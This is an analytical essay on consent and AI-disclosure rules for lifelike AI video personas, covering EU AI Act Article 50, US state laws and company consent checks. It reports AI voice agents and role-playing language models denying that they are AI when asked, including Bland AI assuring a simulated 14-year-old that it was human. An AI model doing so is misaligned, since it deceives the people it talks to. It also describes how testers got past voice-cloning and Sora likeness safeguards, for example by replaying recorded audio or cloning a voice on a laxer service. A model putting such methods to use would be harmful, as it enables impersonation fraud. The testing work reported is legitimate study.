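To consent, people must know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Their consent must cover a particular use, and they must be able to withdraw it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets much the same conditions when a company relies on consent.

| Condition | Person copied | Person on the call |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Who will use the face, for what, and that a model will choose the words | That the other party is a machine, and what it infers from their face and voice |
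| Freedom | Refusing doesn't cost them the job | They can get the same service another way |
| Scope | Named roles, subjects and a period of time | This conversation, without later profiling or training |
| Withdrawal | The company deletes the copy and stops using it | They can turn the camera off, leave, and have the recording deleted |

For the person copied, the scope of consent is the hardest condition to meet. A persona that speaks 150 words a minute for half of a 20-minute call says about 1,500 words, or 1.5 million over a thousand calls. Reading those transcripts at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and the callers would already have heard every word. OpenAI lets people see and delete every video its Sora app makes with their likeness, including other users' drafts, but a live call has no draft to review.

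The person can therefore agree only to kinds of use. Tavus' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) takes this approach for the stock actors whose faces it offers to all its customers. Customers must not suggest that the actor personally holds an opinion or has a condition, and they need written permission to use the face in political campaigns, fundraising or news. Scientific American describes a possible market in which people license their digital doubles like stock photos and set the terms and price. But a digital double, unlike a stock photo, can answer questions, so an actor who agreed to sell insurance could be shown giving medical advice if the language model fails to follow its instructions.

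Researchers are also working on ways to check who controls a likeness. Earlier researchers tried to recognise the person controlling a synthetic face from their mannerisms, and *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) extends the idea to cloned voices. These methods could confirm that an actor is operating their own digital double, or expose a stranger on a face-swap call. They don't help with a live AI persona, because there is no person controlling it to recognise.

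Withdrawing consent works only where somebody can enforce it. Tavus' policy requires customers to respect a request to withdraw, and the person copied can also write to Tavus directly. That could end the use of the person's face on Tavus' platform, but it would not stop someone else from animating the person's photograph with free software on their own computer.

### How companies check consent

D-ID, one of Tavus' competitors, publishes a fairly thorough procedure for its instant avatars:

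1. The person records a consent statement live by webcam. D-ID doesn't accept uploads.
2. They read out a changing passcode from the screen, so an old recording won't do.
3. Software transcribes the statement and compares it with the script.
4. Face recognition checks that the same person appears in the statement and in the footage for the avatar.
5. A third-party tool compares the two voices.

HeyGen also requires a live consent video. Someone making an avatar of another person can send that person a code to scan, so that they can record the consent statement on their own phone. Only enterprise customers may upload a recording instead.

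The passcode shows that the recording is new, and the matching shows that both clips contain the same face and voice, but neither step establishes whose they are. In principle, a fraudster could make the clips match by using the same face swap and cloned voice in both. D-ID also saves a valid statement and lets the account holder reuse it, so one recording could authorise avatars that the speaker didn't have in mind.

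An identity document would connect the face to a name. The person would photograph a passport and take a live selfie, and software would compare the two. D-ID's list has no such step. Adding one would mean collecting more sensitive data, which needs its own consent. Entrust's *Onfido US Biometric Privacy Laws notices and consent (US)* describes a screen that American users must accept before starting an identity check.

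Tavus asks people for a spoken statement that identifies them and shows they understand what they are agreeing to, and it says its staff review each video. *Training Your Replica*, an older Tavus guide, accepted written consent by email or Slack for existing footage, but such a message is weak evidence of who wrote it.

Tavus' procedure has a larger gap. According to its undated help page, Tavus requires a consent video only for real footage, not for a still image or AI-generated footage. Customers may copy famous or dead people without consent if the footage is fully synthetic, and they accept liability for the result. But the Acceptable Use Policy, in force since 14 April 2026, bans replicas of real people, including public figures, without their explicit consent, so the help page may be out of date. If it is still accurate, someone can upload a photograph of an ex-partner without passing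 the consent check required for two minutes of video.

That exception matters more for Griffin, which can make a face from one photograph. If Tavus applies it there too, the easiest way to copy a person will have no check. Tavus says every likeness it uses "exists with permission and purpose", but it can't know that about an image whose subject it never contacted.

### Tests of the checks

Published tests have mostly covered voices. In March 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration (IT Brew, 2025). The testers could easily use these services to clone a voice from publicly available audio, according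 to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

The other two services did somewhat better. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got past this by playing recorded audio during the check (Dataconomy, 2025). Descript required users to read out a consent statement. IT Brew calls this easy to bypass, while Dataconomy calls it hard to fake except with a clone from another service. Four of the six services would make such a clone for anyone who ticked a box, so a user could get past Descript's check by first cloning the voice on one of them.

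Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and law students at UCLA tested Speechify again. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) states that Speechify asked users to read a script but accepted a recording of any words. Users could also upload a file instead. After that, they only had to tick a box. A clip of 5 to 60 seconds was enough, and the plan that included cloning cost $19 a month. The testers cloned a private individual and Joe Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat the message from a fraudulent robocall that told New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary. The group has since filed the complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The complaint presents one side's case, but its tests would be easy to repeat.

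The Turkish speech system described in *Alania-2* (2026) requires a live reading and a voice match for professional voice clones. For instant clones, the paper acknowledges that only the user's own statement of consent "stands in the way of misuse".

Face checks have had less testing. Sora scanned users' faces and checked that a live person was present before it let them add their likeness. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so could benefit from such findings, told Time (2025) that it got past Sora's safeguards within 24 hours. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, despite OpenAI's opt-in policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called these videos unintentional and strengthened its controls. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI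 later let users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that they had consent, but it applied stricter moderation than for other likenesses.

These tests show that the checks can be bypassed, but not how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. Unlike a tick-box, a live match will still stop a casual user with a clip of a colleague.

### Likeness law in late 2026

The United States has no general federal right over digital copies of a person, but the NO FAKES Act would create one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove replicas that the person portrayed hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*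 (2026) reports that a platform could be liable for up to $750,000 per work.

On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill appears to be the NO FAKES Act.

| Law | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, US | Would give people a federal right over replicas of their voice and likeness | Passed committee 18 June 2026; apparently blocked on the Senate floor 30 September |
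| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Signed 19 May 2025; removal duty began 19 May 2026 |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Protects a person's voice as well as their name and image, and can reach makers of cloning tools | In force since 1 July 2024 |
| Replica contract law, California | Makes some vague contract clauses about digital replicas unenforceable | In force since 1 January 2025 |
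| Copyright amendment, Denmark | Would give people control over realistic digital imitations of them, until 50 years after death | Announced June 2025; planned start 31 March 2026 |
| GDPR, EU | Requires a legal basis for using a living person's image or voice | Has applied since 25 May 2018 |

The date given for the Danish law comes from the government's draft, so anyone relying on the law should first check whether parliament kept that date.

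Pennsylvania and Washington also have laws against forged digital likenesses. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify violates both of these laws and Tennessee's, but a court would have to decide how far a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do.

Most of these laws suit files better than live calls. A platform can take down a video after a complaint, but a live persona has finished speaking before anyone can complain, and a private call may leave nothing to remove. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Danish draft both apply to material that someone publishes or shares. The GDPR also covers making the copy, so a business that builds a persona from someone's photograph needs a legal basis even if only one person ever sees the result. That requirement is harder to enforce against a criminal abroad.

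### What the person on the call agrees to

Callers who are told they are speaking to an AI may still have no choice about it. Tavus promotes its personas for uses that include hiring and education. An applicant who must interview with a persona to get a job hasn't freely agreed to it in any strong sense. Under the GDPR, consent is doubtful where one side has much more power than the other. An employer could offer a human interviewer, though candidates would have to trust that asking for one wouldn't count against them.

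Agreeing to talk to a machine is also different from agreeing to let it analyze one's face. Tavus' 2025 perception model, Raven-0, watched the user continuously instead of taking occasional snapshots, according to Enterprise AI World. Tavus says that Griffin tracks expressions and pauses as well as words. Even callers familiar with chatbots may not expect this, since most chatbots can't see them.

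Some of this analysis is necessary for well-timed replies. A system can use a frown to time its next sentence and then discard the observation, or it can store a record that the caller seemed anxious whenever money came up. A caller could reasonably accept the first use but refuse the second, so deployers could ask for consent to each separately and let people turn off the camera without losing the service.

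A caller may find it hard to learn which of these happened. Tavus' *Privacy Policy* doesn't cover information that the company processes for its business customers, so the caller has to ask the deployer, which may know little about how the model works.

### Reading emotions under EU law

The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes in order to identify someone. This covers software that measures a caller's face to confirm their identity. It may not cover software that measures the same face to judge whether the caller is upset, unless the result reveals other specially protected information, such as an illness. The ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

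The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that the data can identify anyone. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. A system that infers from a trembling voice that a caller is sad fits this definition, but a cascade whose language model receives only a transcript does not, even if the model makes the same guess from the caller's words.

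Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so an AI persona may not infer from a job candidate's face whether they are nervous. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

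The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and school doesn't cover a persona that notices a customer's anger on a support call. The Act treats emotion recognition outside those settings as high-risk, and the deployer must tell people that it is in use. The Commission's guidelines also allow emotion recognition in staff training if the results never reach human resources and can't affect anyone's career. Under those conditions, a nurse could probably use a persona to practice giving bad news.

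It is less clear whether Griffin infers emotions in the legal sense. Under the Act's recitals, merely detecting an obvious smile or frown doesn't count, but concluding from it that someone is happy does. A model that generates video directly from video might show a concerned face when a caller cries, without labelling the caller "sad". Tavus could argue that this is only a reaction to an expression, but that argument is difficult to make because the company's stated mission, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), was for AI to understand expressions, tone and body language and interpret what they mean.

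Tavus' policy forbids customers to use its platform for anything the AI Act classes as prohibited or high-risk. The Act classes AI that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, whether or not it reads emotions. Tavus advertises an AI interviewer, but a European customer who let it score applicants would seem to break the policy.

American law varies by state. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry, and people can sue companies that don't. Software that reads expressions may involve such a scan, depending on how it works.

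### A dead parent

A mother who has died can't give or withdraw consent. If she recorded interviews for her grandchildren, she consented to the recordings, but probably not to new answers in her voice. No amount of data about her could settle what she would have thought of a son-in-law she never met. The same is true of a question Seth asks in Nautilus, what Henry VIII would have thought about Netflix.

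There is some evidence that such replicas can help the bereaved. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports a small study of chatbot versions of dead relatives, which suggests that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making these chatbots feel real. The study counts a little against Seth's prediction that replicas will stop people grieving properly, though a chatbot is very different from a lifelike face on a call. It is less reassuring for the dead, because if relatives are satisfied with a replica that gets the facts wrong, nobody has much reason to correct what it says in the dead person's name.

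The law offers the mother little protection. The GDPR covers only living people, although EU countries can add rules of their own. California protects the likenesses of the dead for 70 years, but only if they had commercial value, which excludes most parents. Heirs sometimes step in, as the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. did after Sora users made disrespectful videos of him. McCarty quotes a joint statement in which OpenAI and the estate say they worked together on how his likeness appears. Most families have no such influence, and siblings may disagree. The best evidence of a parent's wishes is a written instruction saying whether she minds a replica, who may use it and when it should end. Without one, her children have to guess what she wanted, even if they own the rights to her likeness.

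### Old contracts, blended faces and lookalikes

An actor who signed away her recordings "in all media" in 1998 could hardly have meant a model that holds new conversations in her voice. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of speech models, says that licences for the original recordings don't necessarily amount to consent to generate new sentences in someone's voice, so its synthetic speech is available only to people who identify themselves and sign an agreement. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) mentions a public voice model reportedly trained on about 6.95 million clips taken from commercial visual novels and distributed without the voice actors' consent.

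California's law on digital replica contracts can help with old agreements, since it applies to any new performance by a replica from 2025 onwards. But it voids a clause allowing a replica only if the replica does work the actor would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the actor. An actor who had a lawyer in 1998 might still be bound by a clause that nobody understood at the time.

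When a face is blended from many people, consent to the use of their photographs is a separate question from consent to the use of the finished face. Each person whose photograph went into the blend has an interest in how the company got it. But if nobody can recognise any of them in the finished face, it is hard to say that it uses anyone's likeness. The proportions matter less than recognition, because a blend of 500 people could still look like one of them. Tavus' exemption for AI-generated footage makes sense for a true blend, but it also covers an AI-generated clip of a living person, and only the customer's word distinguishes one from the other.

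An invented face will resemble some real people even if it copies none of them. If a face-matching program confused two unrelated people only once in a million comparisons, it would match any invented face to about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A company can't ask all of them for consent, so a chance resemblance can't be wrong in itself. The company becomes responsible when it chooses the face because of the resemblance, or keeps using it after learning that people mistake it for a particular person.

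Voices raise the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson said it sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said the voice was another actor's natural speaking voice. If Johansson could forbid every similar voice, the other actor would lose the right to license her own voice. But a company that hires a soundalike because the star refused is imitating the star, even though the soundalike consented.

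### The people Tavus deceived

Callers in the Griffin-Lite study knew they were taking part in research, but learned only afterwards that their partner was a machine. Research ethics allows some deception of this kind. The University of Utah IRB, a board that reviews research on people, requires researchers to justify the deception and debrief participants fully. Participants must also be able to ask questions, withdraw and have their data removed. The Northwestern University IRB prohibits deception about anything significant enough to affect people's willingness to take part.

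Some callers would surely have declined to take part had they known their partner was a machine. They were talking on camera about their hopes for the year, and some people would not want to share that with a company's AI. Tavus could have found out how many would have declined by asking them at the end.

Some research platforms deal with this by asking for consent in advance. Prolific invites people to deception studies only if they have said they are generally comfortable with them, though participants can't tell which studies involve deception. It also forbids these studies to collect identifying information without participants' knowledge. This consent is limited, because people don't know what they will be misled about, but it is better than none. SecurityLab describes Tavus' platform only as independent, so it isn't clear whether its callers had agreed to anything similar.

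Other experiments have enrolled people without telling them first. Readers of the newsletter Science Says learned by email that they had just taken part in a randomised experiment on personalised and AI-made video. On Reddit, researchers used AI bots to try to persuade users who did not know they were in a study. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* summarises the defence that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. That is a good reason to hide the details from volunteers, but a poor reason to experiment on people without their consent.

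Tavus' study is easier to defend than the Reddit experiment because its callers had at least signed up for research and learned the truth promptly. The debriefing came too late to obtain consent for the conversation, but it could still let callers decide what happened to any recordings of their faces and voices. SecurityLab's account mentions the debriefing but no offer to delete recordings.

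## The duty to say that the caller is an AI

Disclosure means telling the person on the call that they are dealing with an AI, early enough for them to act on it. A bank's customer or a job applicant needs to know before answering the first question, although a volunteer in an experiment can be told after the call.

If someone posts the middle of a call online, viewers won't hear a disclosure made at the start, so the recording needs a label too. Proof of identity is separate from both, because it establishes who is behind the call. A caller can say "I'm an AI assistant from your bank" without proving that it comes from the bank.

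### Red flags and restaurant bookings

In 2016 the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing red flag" law. The name refers to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. A live persona that introduces itself as an AI would meet the second requirement, but a face as lifelike as Griffin's would still violate the first. Later laws have mostly required disclosure without limiting how human a system can seem.

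In May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, software that telephoned businesses to make bookings. In calls to a hair salon and a restaurant, Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the staff who answered gave no sign of noticing that the caller was software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised to have Duplex identify itself as an AI.

The salon and restaurant staff weren't Google's customers. They hadn't installed anything or accepted any terms, so they could learn that the caller was an AI only from the call itself. Most people who get a call from a live persona will be in the same position.

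Duplex also depended on people more than the recordings suggested. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that human operators started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on about 15% of those the software started, so a person took part in roughly 36% of all calls. A single notice at the start of a call, stating whether the caller is a person or software, becomes false if one takes over from the other.

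### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest explanation of it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which builds a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it to interact with other people.

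| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty on a live persona call | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Build the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated sound and video so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people if the system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
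| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(5) | Both | Give this information clearly, accessibly and by the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |

The EU postponed only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only for older systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) confirms that the EU formally adopted this delay, which ended on 2 December. Griffin came out in October, so it would have had no extra time if Tavus had offered it in Europe.

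### What the provider must build in

Article 50(1) lets the provider choose the form of the notice, but the Commission says that a line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark, a special tone, or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough on its own. "This system uses LLMs" also fails, because it describes the technology without telling people that they aren't talking to a person.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, AI companions, and calls with children or elderly people. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that they are confused about whether it is one.

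AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. A persona that phones a restaurant for a customer would have to say that it is an AI and that it is calling for the customer. The Commission suggests verifiable credentials for this where feasible. Without them, the restaurant has to rely on what the persona says.

These duties apply to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use the system's output, though unforeseeable or unauthorised use alone does not trigger them. The provider must ensure that people are told the caller is an AI, whoever deploys the system. A setting that lets customers turn the notice off would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

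Someone who releases a complete interactive system under an open-source licence has the same duties as a company that sells one. These duties do not apply to someone who releases only a component. AVTR-1's motion model looks like a component because it only animates a face, so the duty would fall on whoever connects it to a voice and a language model and puts the result into service.

### When is it obvious?

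The provider doesn't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, applying it only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. General knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a realistic avatar in a virtual world open to the public.

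Griffin-Lite wouldn't qualify for this exception, since 26 of 54 callers took it for a person. A less realistic persona might not either. Most adults would know that a talking Theodore Roosevelt was artificial, but the Commission says providers can't rely on obviousness when children or people with cognitive disabilities may use the system. A European museum with a similar figure should therefore put up a sign saying that it is an AI.

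The Act also exempts scientific research. One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Tavus' study: researchers who test whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human needn't disclose the AI, provided that the system is used only for research. Griffin-Lite is an early version of a commercial product, so it is doubtful that this exemption applies. The Act separately exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and an online call with recruited strangers might count as either. If Tavus ran the study before August, it needed no exemption because the duty did not yet exist.

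A bank that wants to test its staff with a fake executive may struggle to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has no exception for training. Its exemption for preventing crime covers only systems that the law authorises for that purpose. The Act allows early notice, so the bank could argue that it gave notice when it told staff to expect such a call within three months. But staff wouldn't know which call it was, and the test would fail if the persona had to admit to being an AI when asked. This legitimate use may therefore be unlawful in the EU, at least if AI runs the call.

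### What the deployer must say

Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose a deepfake, which the Act defines as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented face counts, although an ordinary reading of the word would exclude it.

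This reading fits the purpose of the law, since an invented recruiter can deceive an applicant just as a copy of a real one can. But it stretches the word "existing" well beyond its ordinary meaning, and a company fined over an invented face could reasonably challenge the fine in court. The dispute may matter little for a live persona, because Article 50(1) requires a notice anyway.

On a face-swap call, the target is talking to a human, so the duty to disclose an interactive AI doesn't seem to apply. But the swapped face is still a deepfake, which Article 50(4) requires the deployer to disclose even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

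People who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as showing a brother a deepfake for fun, have no duties as deployers. The Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone economic benefit as professional, so this exemption does not cover a gang that defrauds pensioners every day. A scam compound that targets Europeans is therefore required, on paper, to label its personas.

Article 50(3) also requires deployers to notify people if a persona reads their emotions. Deployers don't have to explain why the system does this, and they can combine the notice with the announcement that the persona is an AI.

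### Fines and complaints

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000, and a company with a turnover of €2 billion at most €60 million. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them.

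A customer who never realises that a caller was an AI can't complain, so the most convincing personas are the least likely to draw complaints. The authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, for example by calling a company's published service and checking whether the notice appears.

### What the code adds for live video

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns parts of Article 50 into detailed instructions. The European Commission and a board of national representatives have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code covers Article 50(2), (4) and (5). It does not cover Article 50(1), the duty that matters most on a live AI call, for which there are only guidelines.

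The instructions for labeling live video seem to have become weaker during drafting. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* describes a first draft in which real-time video would carry a disclaimer at the start and a small icon throughout. In the final version, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), long or live video repeats the label at intervals to reach people who join late or see only a clip. A viewer who looks between those repeats will not see a label, whereas the first draft's icon would have stayed on screen.

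The EU also offers free icons built around the letters "AI". In user tests, they worked better with a word of text beside them, according to Commission guidance reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The label should sit inside the picture or in an equivalent overlay, and stay visible if someone reshares the video. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) warns designers that a label that appears for only a second does not comply.

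*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that the code encourages providers who sign it to let customers add a visible label to whatever they generate. This option helps honest customers, but a dishonest one can leave it off.

The marking duty has its own exception for live use. The Commission accepts that a provider may leave real-time content unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible, people know the content is artificial, and nobody records, stores or passes it on. A persona call that the deployer records for training doesn't meet the last condition.

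### Rules outside Europe

American states have adopted narrower rules. The table covers those in California, Maine, New York and Utah, along with the main rules in China and South Korea.

| Law | Who is bound | When notice is due | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots, since July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot online to mislead people about a sale or an election | Before the deception | Attorney general, up to $2,500 per violation under unfair competition law |
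| California, companions, since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, companions, since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| Maine, since September 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could think the AI is human | Unfair trade practices law |
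| Utah, since May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | Businesses, and licensed professions such as medicine | When a consumer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk professional dealings | Consumer protection agency, up to $2,500 per violation |
| China, labelling rules, since September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who publish AI content | On the content itself, including the opening frame of a video | Internet regulator and other agencies |
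| South Korea, AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Businesses that develop or offer AI | In advance, with clear marking of realistic fakes | Science ministry, up to 30 million won |

California's bot law requires proof that the user meant to mislead, and it covers public-facing websites and apps, so a private video call might fall outside it. Maine's law fits a live persona better because its test is only whether a reasonable consumer could be misled.

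Utah's general rule requires a business to disclose that the caller is an AI only if the consumer asks. More than half of the callers in Tavus' study never considered that they might be talking to an AI, so this rule would not have helped them. New York's three-hour reminder was designed for AI companions and would not appear during a ten-minute call.

China has the most detailed labelling instructions, but its rules let a user request content without a visible label. The provider must first make the user responsible for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months. The record helps police trace a fake later, but it doesn't inform the person on the call. Separate Chinese draft rules for humanlike AI, published in December 2025, proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

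South Korea's maximum fine is roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. In late 2026, a company there has a legal duty to disclose but probably faces no immediate fine if it doesn't.

### Does telling people change what they do?

Telling customers that the caller is an AI can greatly reduce sales. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When customers weren't told it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curter and thought it was less knowledgeable and less caring.

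This is the closest evidence to a live persona, since customers heard a convincing voice and made a real decision. But it is several years old, and the fall was smaller among customers with experience of AI, which many more people have now.

A study of written arguments found a different result. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. More than 90% of people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the messages changed their views. A reader can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a customer on a sales call also has to decide whether to trust the seller. If that explains the difference, disclosure will protect people more from a persona that relies on rapport or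 authority, as in romance fraud, than from one that relies on a stream of plausible claims.

A warning may also fail to undo the effect of what someone has seen. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who had been warned, and who believed the warning, still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. Someone on a call who knows that the "chief executive" is an AI persona might still get the impression that the real chief executive wants the deal done.

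Labels can make people doubt accurate information too. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Some patients could likewise disregard correct advice from a hospital persona because it is labelled as AI.

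Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned that a reply came from an AI. If the comfort came from believing that a person had listened, the recipient has good reason to want to know the source, even if the label makes the reply less comforting.

### The price of honesty

In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people consistently trusted those who admitted using AI in their work, such as teachers who used it for grading, less than those who said nothing. They trusted people even less when someone else revealed the AI use.

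Disclosing the AI therefore preserves more trust than hiding it only if customers are likely enough to find out. Let *d* be the trust a company loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount it loses if a customer discovers the AI was hidden, and *q* the chance of that discovery. A company that hides the AI loses *q* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *q* is below *d*/*e*. If a company would lose 15 points of trust by disclosing and 25 if found out, hiding the AI would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 60%.

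The amounts in this example are invented, but Tavus' results show how realism changes the calculation. When asked, 40 of 41 callers (98%) recognised the older system as an AI, so a company would gain little by hiding that fact. Only 28 of 54 (52%) recognised Griffin-Lite, which is below the example's threshold. Callers who aren't asked would presumably notice even less often. As personas improve, companies have less commercial reason to disclose voluntarily, so disclosure depends more on a legal duty.

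### Models that claim to be human

A persona must also say that it is an AI when someone asks, and language models do not reliably do this when instructed to play a person. In 300 attempts, the models that Gressel and colleagues tested never admitted to being an AI.

Commercial telephone agents have also claimed to be human. In 2024 WIRED tested a voice agent from Bland AI. The reporters had it pose as a caller from a dermatology clinic, and it told an imaginary 14-year-old patient to upload photographs of her thigh and assured her that it was human. In later tests it denied being an AI even though it had not been instructed to.

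Alex Diep's 2025 paper *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* tested 16 downloadable models in 19,200 trials. Diep gave them professional roles and asked where their expertise came from. When first asked, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI 31% of the time, and those playing a neurosurgeon 3.5%. A company that tests its AI in one role therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way in another. Larger models did not reliably disclose this more often.

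The safer design uses a separate program to detect when someone asks whether the caller is an AI and play a fixed reply, instead of letting the AI character answer. The customer's instructions can't change that reply. The program will still miss some cases. "Are you a robot?" is easy to detect, but "You sound a bit too perfect, love" is harder. If people ask in some form in 10% of calls and the program catches 95% of those, then in a million calls 5,000 people will get whatever answer the character generates.

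### A notice for a ten-minute call

If a dental practice uses a persona to call patients about their treatment, the following design would give most of them a fair chance of knowing that they are talking to an AI.

Before any small talk, the persona says, "Hello, I'm an AI calling for Northgate Dental. There is no person on this call." At 150 words a minute, those 15 words take six seconds, or 1% of a ten-minute call. Full-duplex systems, which listen while they speak, stop talking when interrupted, so an early "Hello? Can you hear me?" from the person being called could cut the announcement off. The software should restart the announcement after each interruption until the person has heard all of it.

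A label stays in the picture throughout. The EU code suggests the top right-hand corner, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, but a phone may crop that corner out. Griffin's picture is 1,280 by 720 pixels. If an upright phone fills its screen with the middle of the picture, it shows a strip only about 405 pixels wide and cuts off both top corners. The label should therefore sit above the character's head. It should also be large, because a group call may shrink the picture to a quarter of its width. Letters 72 pixels high, a tenth of the picture's height, would still be 18 pixels high at that size, while letters half as tall would be hard to read.

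The persona repeats the announcement that it is an AI after five minutes and whenever someone joins. With only the five-minute reminder, people who joined in the first five minutes would wait two and a half minutes on average to hear it, and people who joined later would never hear it. The software can detect a new connection, but it can't detect someone who sits down beside a person already on the call.

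| Part of the notice | What defeats it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken opening | Joining late, poor hearing, a muted loudspeaker | The label, captions, a reminder |
| Label in the picture | Cropping, a tiny window, poor eyesight, joining by telephone | The spoken announcements |
| Spoken reminders | Leaving before the next one, poor hearing, a short clip | The label, captions |
| Truthful answer when asked | Never thinking to ask, or asking in a way that software misses | The other three |

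A blind patient who joins the call late misses the opening announcement and can't see the label, so they have to wait for a reminder or ask. A screen reader can't read words that are part of a video image, so the call page should also carry the notice as ordinary text. A deaf patient needs captions for the announcements.

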